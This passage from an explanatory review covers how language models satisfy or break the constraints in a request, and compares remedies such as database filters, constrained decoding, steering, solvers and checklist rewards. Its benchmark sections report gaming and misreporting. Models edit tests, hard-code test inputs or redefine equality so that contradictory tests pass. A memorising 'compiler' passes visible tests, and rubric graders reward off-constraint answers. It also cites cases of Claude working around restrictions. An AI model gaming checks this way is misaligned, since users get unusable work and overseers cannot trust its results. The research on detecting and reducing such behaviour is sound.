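Goldstein and colleagues also built an alternative training set, LIFT-Train, which asks for documents with particular content in each section. A judge checks the content, and the result counts towards the reward. When trained on LIFT-Train, the same model kept writing responses of several hundred words. Its score on the matching test, LIFT-Bench, rose from 42.3% to 82.2%, but its scores on IFBench and AdvancedIF rose by only about one point each. The large gain comes partly from familiarity, because LIFT-Bench uses the same kinds of task and the same judge as LIFT-Train. The stable length is better evidence that rewarding content helps. Length also stayed stable when the researchers trained on prompts in a format closer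 to IFTrain's.

Yoon and colleagues found a similar trade-off across five versions of three small models. Training on constraint checkers raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 44.93%, while response quality, rated by GPT-5.6 Sol on a 1-to-10 scale, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. They also compared three pairs of published models from the open OLMo 3 family, before and after reinforcement learning. In each pair, the later version met more constraints but gave worse answers. The reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so constraint rewards may not explain the whole decline.

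Larger models can show the same pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation, which three LLM judges rated 9.33 on average. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4". That answer passed the check but received a quality rating of 2.00.

Rewarding only the second factor also fails. When Yoon and colleagues added a reward for responses that the original model would have found likely without the constraint, training produced repeated phrases, which are predictable but useless. Their eventual method, CALIF, gives a small bonus for likelihood within a set range and no reward at all above it. It kept quality at 4.59 and raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64%, about ten points below what training on the checkers alone achieved. Some of the gain from checkers alone probably came from responses that neglected the task.

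The response "China" fits the definition of specification gaming because it satisfies the checker without providing the chapter. But a response can satisfy a constraint without doing the task even when no one has rewarded that behavior.

### The cost of banning commas

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked models 40 questions that call for detailed answers, then repeated the questions with a small ban added, such as "Do not use any commas". An LLM judge compared the two answers side by side. The comma ban lowered comprehensiveness by 19% for Mistral-7B, 27% for Llama-3.1-8B and 61% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Averaged over eight bans, the loss ranged from 17% to 48% across seven models. The models mostly obeyed the bans, so failure to comply doesn't explain the losses.

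Shorter answers aren't always worse, but in a sample of 192 pairs, the restricted answers kept only 49.8% of the factual claims in the originals. Ten human evaluators, who didn't know which answer was which, also found large losses.

The models could write fuller answers under the same bans. When Llama-3.1-8B answered freely and then rewrote its answer without commas or without the word "the", it kept 96% of the original length on average, compared with 49% when it had to follow the ban from the start. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 59% when rewriting, compared with 13% when following the ban from the start.

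The researchers trace the problem to instruction tuning, because versions of the models without it showed only small and inconsistent effects. They suggest that tuning teaches a narrow set of answer patterns, which a ban on a common word or symbol disrupts. If so, a model can fail the task because of a learned habit, even if no grader rewarded the short answers. However, the experiment tested only fairly old models, not recent frontier ones.

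### Constraints the answer already met

A comma ban changes what the model may write. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, avoided this complication by adding constraints that a model's correct answer already met. They took mathematics, coding and question-answering problems that a model had solved, derived five constraints from each solution, such as its length or method, and asked for the solution again with those constraints stated.

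Even so, the models failed some of the problems they had just solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again solved 91.4% of these problems on average, and 85.0% of the questions that required combining several facts. GPT-4.1-mini again solved only 50.8% of the coding problems. In a separate mathematics test with up to 16 required keywords, the models met more than 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems.

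About half of the roughly 11-point loss appeared without any constraint. As a control, Qi and colleagues reworded the mathematics problems to match the length of the constrained versions without adding constraints. Six models solved an average of 94.6% of the reworded problems and 89.4% of the constrained ones. The drop on reworded problems may have occurred because the researchers had selected problems that each model had already solved once, sometimes by luck. That drop is too large a share of the total to ignore, although the researchers consider it negligible.

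Adding constraints to a prompt to prevent on-topic violations can make the answer worse, even when they introduce no new requirements.

### When the tests contradict the specification

Programming has the clearest cases of output that breaks the user's specification but satisfies the grader. Programmers usually check code with *unit tests*, short programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written specification. In one task, a function had to count the integers in a range that met certain conditions. The correct count for one input was 2, but the altered test required 3. Models had instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any solution that passed had broken an instruction.

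When a single expected value was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks based on SWE-bench, which uses real bugs in large software projects. It passed 54% when the tests contradicted each other as well as the specification. On LiveCodeBench's shorter, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with a single wrong value. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't describe current ones.

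Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized the test input and returned the wrong value that the test required, or changed what "equal" meant so that every comparison succeeded. Whether the result counts as an on-topic violation depends on how useful it still is to the user. A function that gives one wrong count for one unusual input may be nearly as useful as a correct one, but a function that a programmer can't trust on any input is much closer to an on-topic violation like the wheat loaf.

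*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme example, a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. It was on topic and passed tests, but it couldn't do a compiler's job of translating new programs into a form that a computer can run.

SpecBench has 30 tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. Agents can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combine those features in ways the specification requires. The researchers measure gaming by the gap

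Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. But Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did 43 to 48 percentage points worse on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organized its repeated attempts. Gaps between visible and hidden test results tended to be larger on bigger programs.

A gap doesn't prove gaming. Combining features is harder than building each one, so an agent that tried honestly could pass the first set of tests and fail the second. Krakovna and colleagues note that a better learning algorithm may find loopholes that a weaker one would miss, and Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally exploited the altered tests more often (though newer Claude models did so less than Claude Sonnet 3.7). In SpecBench, by contrast, weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if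 many of the failures were ordinary mistakes.

Similar behaviour occurs outside coding benchmarks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions during tasks.

### Testing whether a violation is gaming

The most informative test is to change what the grader checks. A researcher could train two copies of a model on the same recipe requests and have the grader check for excluded ingredients in only one copy's recipes. If the other copy then uses excluded ingredients more often than the original model did, it has learned to do so from the reward. Improvement in the checked copy isn't enough to show specification gaming, because practice with feedback would also help a model that was merely careless or ignorant.

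Zhong and colleagues tried the simpler change of hiding the tests from the models, and the rate of exploitation fell almost to zero. This was almost certain to happen, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong expected value it can't see. The result confirms that the visible tests made the exploits possible, but it is only weak evidence about why a model used them.

Asking the model to state the constraint is less useful. A wrong answer suggests that the model has misread or lost the constraint, but a right answer is consistent with several explanations, because models often break constraints they can restate. A system can also game a specification it can't describe, as the robot that flipped the Lego block did.

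Whether the model discloses the violation is somewhat better evidence. A recipe with a note saying it contains wheat is more likely to be marked down, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader would tend to omit the note. A model that hadn't detected the wheat would omit it too, so the omission is evidence of gaming only if the model can identify the problem when asked.

Instructions also affect whether models disclose a conflict. On altered LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed more than 85% with instructions only to implement the specification without changing the tests. Removing an instruction to "pass all tests" made little difference. With instructions to stop and explain any flawed tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

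On the harder SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 still had a violation rate of 54% with a similar prompt. Zhong and colleagues then gave the models a set phrase they could use to end the task and request human help. GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Many of the two OpenAI models' violations therefore depended on having to keep submitting code after the tests had failed.

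## Ways to make outputs keep the constraint

Some remedies change the system around a model without changing the model itself. One gives the model a way to stop and ask for help, and several others act before, during or after writing. Other remedies change the model through training. Better prompts and mid-conversation checkpoints help some models, but they can't guarantee that an output keeps any constraint.

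### Filtering before the model writes

If a database records the relevant facts, ordinary software can remove violating items before a language model sees them. In *MACS*, Huang, Beygi and colleagues (2026) built a laptop-shopping assistant that does this. A language model reads the shopper's message and fills in fields, such as a maximum price or an excluded brand. Code turns those fields into a database query, and the assistant can recommend only products the query returns.

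Brand exclusions then go through a second filter, which searches product titles, because some catalogue entries have "New" or "Recertified" in the brand field instead of the manufacturer's name. A used HP laptop with "Recertified" as its brand would pass the first filter, but the second would remove it if its title included "HP".

The researchers switched off the database filter to measure its effect. On the 19 queries with a brand constraint, the average share of recommended products that met it fell from 100% to 68.4%. The pass rate on all 225 test queries fell only from 85.3% to 81.3%, so the broken constraint was again barely visible in an average. The filter also adds little time. A database search took about 0.45 seconds of a typical 4.6-second response, and the language model took nearly all the rest.

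MACS also stores the fields between turns. When the researchers erased them after each turn but left the conversation in the model's context, the share of successful runs on ten scripted conversations fell from 72% to 52%. As in DriftBench, having the instructions in context wasn't enough to make the model follow them reliably.

If fewer than three products meet every requirement, MACS drops optional specifications, least important first, and shows the shopper which ones it dropped. It never drops a price ceiling or a brand exclusion. This fixed order is a guess about which constraint is the defining one, and it will sometimes be wrong. Someone who needs a particular graphics card for work might rather pay more than do without it.

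A filter guarantees only that the recorded values match the extracted fields. This guarantee is strong for prices, brands and other properties with reliable fields, and it could extend to place and date if each document recorded them. Score adjustments such as CoDeR and E-SENS give a weaker guarantee because they mostly move violating results down the list. But a filter can't enforce a constraint like "simple enough for my mother" unless someone has recorded which printers are simple.

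### Asking when the constraint is unclear

MACS asks a question first only if the request has fewer than four words and no hard constraint. In *RealWorldShop*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026) propose a broader rule that a shopping agent should ask whenever required information is missing or a hard constraint is ambiguous. They tested agents on a catalogue of 3.28 million products. A language model played customers who reveal their needs gradually and change their minds, and another model judged the conversations.

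Asking clarifying questions helps only if the agent uses the answers. In conversations that the simulated customer abandoned, agents scored 1.25 out of 2 for their clarifying questions, not far below the 1.43 in other conversations. Their score for keeping track of what the customer had told them was 0.23 in the abandoned conversations and 0.98 in the others.

### Blocking words while the model writes

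*Constrained decoding* sets the probability of every forbidden next word to zero and scales up the rest. If *Z* is the total probability of the words that remain, each allowed word *v* gets

*p*′(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / *Z*

This can guarantee that an output is valid computer-readable data, or that a certain string of letters never appears. It can't guarantee that bread is gluten-free. Suppose a recipe has reached "500 grams of", and the developer has banned the word "wheat". With invented probabilities, and treating each phrase as a single step:

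| Next words | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| wheat flour | 0.5 | 0 |
| bread flour | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| spelt flour | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| rice flour | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Bread flour is normally made from wheat, and spelt is a kind of wheat. The chance of getting an ingredient with gluten therefore falls only from 90% to 80%, and the word "wheat", which might have warned the baker, no longer appears. *ChopChop* (2025) defines the constraint in this kind of decoding as a test that a string of characters passes or fails, but whether bread contains gluten depends on what the words refer to.

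A longer list of banned words would catch more ingredients, but it could also block acceptable ones. Banning "wheat" can block "buckwheat", which is gluten-free. Candussio and colleagues had this problem with their Taboo cards. Their first method also banned related word forms, so a card forbidding the Italian phrase "per la miseria" blocked 2,171 word pieces, including common prepositions and articles.

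Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on 98.5% of cards when the forbidden words were blocked, compared with 91.2% when the prompt only listed them. But gpt-oss-20b with reasoning fell from 97.4% to 92.3% with blocking, mostly because it gave away the word that players had to guess, which the block didn't cover.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that blocking can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt and expected format stay the same and the correct answer passes the constraint. Blocking divides that answer's probability by *Z* at each step, and *Z* is never more than 1. In the table, the probability of rice flour rises from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Restricting the format and the possible answers raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points across six small models on a task that asks for the last letters of several names.

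The proof also suggests that a better method for recipes is to allow only ingredients from a list someone has already checked. Constrained decoding can enforce such a list exactly, so a forbidden ingredient can appear only if the list includes it by mistake.

### Steering the model's internal state

*Activation steering* changes the model's internal state as it writes. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024), Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues ran prompts with and without an instruction, averaged the differences in internal state, and added that average when the model answered new prompts. With no formatting instruction in the prompt, this raised compliance from around 10% to around 30%. When the prompt did contain the instruction, steering clearly helped only two of the four models.

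Steering a model too strongly toward a constraint can make its answer wrong. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) tested an earlier method, SpotLight, on mathematics problems with formatting rules. SpotLight got the format right 98.8% of the time, but correct answers fell from 82.7% to 38.0%.

Their own method makes the model attend more to the instruction, then accepts the steered next word only if

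*p*(steered word) ≥ β × *p*(original word)

where both probabilities come from the model without steering, and β is a threshold between 0 and 1. It kept the format right 99.1% of the time and answers right 86.9% of the time. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt did equally well on this test. On IFEval, however, the method raised the share of prompts with every instruction followed from 73.5% to 78.8%, while the examples raised it only to 74.8%. Steering also made the model about 16% slower.

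The safeguard could prevent steering from helping where the usual answer is strongest. With β at 0.5 and the probabilities in the flour table, the method would reject a switch from wheat flour (0.5) to rice flour (0.1), because 0.1 is less than 0.25. Even without the safeguard, steering only shifts probabilities, so it can't guarantee that an output keeps any kind of constraint. In the Taboo test, steering away from the forbidden words without listing them in the prompt produced valid descriptions for 55.7% of cards, far fewer than listing them did.

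### Checking the finished output

A checker can turn the request into a list of requirements and test the model's answer against each one. Researchers have taken this idea further in travel planning. TravelPlanner, a widely used benchmark, contains requests for trips of several days that must respect a budget, a type of accommodation and other conditions. *CRAFT* (2026) cites an early test in which GPT-4 succeeded on only 0.6% of requests. That figure is far out of date, but it led researchers to move the constraints out of the language model.

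In the solver approach, a language model translates the request into variables and rules, and a separate program, the solver, searches for a plan that obeys every rule. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) describes a version in which one model call extracts the requirements and a fixed program does everything else. If the translation is right, any plan the solver returns obeys every encoded rule.

The weak point of solver methods is translating the request into formal rules. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) notes that these methods have trouble extracting information accurately from ordinary language, and *TripScore* (2025) adds that they handle vague wishes badly. A fixed program also covers only the kinds of rule its developers anticipated. If someone asks for a hotel away from noisy nightlife and the program has no variable for noise, the solver can return a plan that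 meets every rule in the program but puts the hotel next to a nightclub.

*U-Define* (2026) handles vague wishes by having users mark each constraint as hard or soft. A formal checker tests the hard constraints and lists any violations for the user, while an LLM judge rates the soft ones. This avoids treating a preference as an absolute rule and lets the user, who knows the purpose, choose the defining constraint.

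Other systems let the language model write the plan and then revise it after each check. *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (2025) first splits the request into parts. It reports a final pass rate 31.3% higher than an earlier check-and-revise method on easy requests, and 12.8% higher on a harder set. More rounds of revision raised the pass rate until it levelled off.

The agent in RealWorldShop checks products against the customer's current requirements before recommending them. It excludes any product that breaks a hard constraint and uses preferences only to rank the rest. If the customer changes the budget, the agent discards search results that depended on the old one. A final check removes product claims that the catalogue doesn't support.

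| System (all based on Qwen3.5-27B) | Successful conversations |
|---|---|
| Model with a prompt | 55% |
| Model with extra training | 65% |
| Model with the control system, no extra training | 71% |
| Both | 82% |
| Both, without the final checks | 68% |

The control system therefore helped more than training did, and the two worked best together. But "success" here means reaching a purchase decision that the product data support, so the table doesn't show how many of the failures came from broken constraints.

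### Rewarding kept constraints in training

The same checklists can serve as training rewards. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) generated checklists for 130,000 real user instructions, with each item weighted from 0 to 100. An LLM judge scored every item, assisted by a program when code could check the answer. Training this way raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on InFoBench from 78.1% to 84.1%. The share of IFEval prompts for which the model followed every instruction, under strict scoring, barely changed (72.5% to 72.6%).

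Grading was the main cost because the judge scored each item 25 times and averaged the results, so one response graded against a ten-item checklist needed 250 scores. Writing the checklists can be cheap. *CM2* (2026), which trains models to use software tools over several turns, reports a cost of about $0.10 per recorded conversation.

The reward was a weighted average, so a response could still make up for a broken defining constraint with other points. Training on checklists may also do little to enforce exclusions such as "contains no gluten". In the checklists that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 90.2% of the weight was on things a response should contain, and only 8.6% was on things it should avoid or get factually right. During training for medical questions, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%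 for the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

One study examined 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit that three stronger judges all refused. In 21.1% of them, the grader had checked only whether the response was broadly on the right topic. Such a grader rewards responses that stay on topic but break the constraint. Using a stronger grader cut the number of wrongly credited responses to about a seventh, but the mix of mistakes stayed nearly the same.

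Developers can gate the reward in training, as they can gate a score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails an essential criterion, and uses code to check criteria wherever possible. Across 15 tests of image understanding, models trained this way averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models trained on final answers alone. The method changed several things at once, so the gate may explain only part of the gain. *CARE* (2026) uses a similar gate for criteria that target reward hacking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applies a gate only within each group of criteria, so a good score in one group can still offset a failure in another.

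Using gating in training, rather than only in grading, can remove the differences in score that a model learns from. Yu and colleagues sample eight responses to a prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If all eight break an essential constraint, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A model that keeps the constraint 10% of the time, independently on each try, would produce such a group 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The gate therefore helps least with the constraints a model breaks most often, unless developers first raise the model's success rate by other means, such as training on good examples.

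Rewarding content as well as form, as LIFT-Train does, can stop a model from neglecting the task. But no reward can guarantee that the model will keep the constraint, because the trained model still chooses words by probability.

### A gluten-free request from start to finish

Suppose someone with coeliac disease asks for a gluten-free bread recipe, and a developer has combined several of these methods.

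| Step | What the system does | How gluten can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Records "gluten-free" as a hard constraint | The model records it as a preference |
| Search | Retrieves only recipes with a gluten-free tag | Someone tagged a recipe wrongly |
| Write | Adapts a recipe, using only ingredients from an approved list | The list includes barley malt extract, or the method says to dust the tin with flour |
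| Check | Looks up every ingredient in product data | The data describe a different brand of baking powder from the one in the baker's cupboard |
| Repair | Replaces any rejected ingredient and checks again | The second check misses gluten in the replacement |
| Deliver | Sends the recipe with a note on labels and shared equipment | The baker skips the note and uses a floury board |

The steps protect against different errors only if they use different sources. A model that wrongly treats malt extract as gluten-free will probably miss it when checking its own recipe, but a check against an outside ingredient database would probably catch it.

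How much a check helps also depends on how often the recipes fail. Let *a* be the share of draft recipes that contain gluten, *m* the share of those that the check misses, and *f* the share of safe recipes that it wrongly rejects. The share of delivered recipes that contain gluten is

*am* / (*am* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*))

With *a* = 0.1, *m* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.05, the check cuts the failure rate from 10% to about 1.2%. If the dish is so hard to adapt that 90% of drafts contain gluten, the same check leaves gluten in about 49% of the recipes it approves. Trying again until a recipe passes doesn't lower that share, because the check can miss gluten in each new draft too.

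### When nothing qualifies

If a request is impossible, every draft breaks the constraint, so a system can deliver a draft only if its check misses the violation. A check that independently misses one violation in ten will approve at least one of ten drafts 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A system that must always produce something will therefore tend to answer impossible requests with outputs that match the topic but break the constraint. It needs a limit on retries, and "nothing satisfies this request" has to count as a correct output.

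Solvers are useful here because some can prove that no combination of the available options meets all the rules. The proof covers only the options and rules in the program, so the accurate answer is "nothing in this catalogue meets the rules". The user can then look elsewhere.

Language models do this less reliably. Huang and colleagues tested eight requests that their catalogue couldn't satisfy, such as a laptop with a top-end RTX 4090 graphics card for $150. A response scored 1 for openly stating the problem, 0.5 for quietly loosening a constraint and 0 for violating one. MACS averaged 0.925, GPT-4o-mini 0.588 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.550. The latter two models received the same products as MACS and were instructed to say when nothing matched.

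The gap probably overstates the design's advantage. MACS had a record of which requirements it had dropped, while the other two, both small and fairly old models, received the resulting products without that record. The scores are also slightly inconsistent, because the paper credits MACS with open disclosure on six of the eight requests, which on this scale could average at most 0.875.

MACS also never returns an empty list. For the $150 request, it would have to show cheaper laptops without the graphics card and explain the change. A labelled substitute like this is fine for a shopper who might accept one. But a wheat loaf is no use to someone with coeliac disease, even if it is honestly labelled, so a system should never drop "gluten-free", even if that means returning no results.

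Yang and colleagues tell their agent to search again or explain the limitation when no product meets every hard constraint. They don't report how often it gives that explanation, and their main measure could discourage it. A conversation counts as a success only if it reaches a purchase decision, so an agent that correctly tells a customer to shop elsewhere would presumably fail.

Evidence from outside shopping is mixed too. Even the best model passed Wu and colleagues' deliberately hard test of impossible requests only about half the time. Minimal pairs would also expose a system that always answers that nothing qualifies. For example, one version could ask for a gluten-free loaf from a shop that has exactly one, and the other could make the same request after that loaf has been sold.
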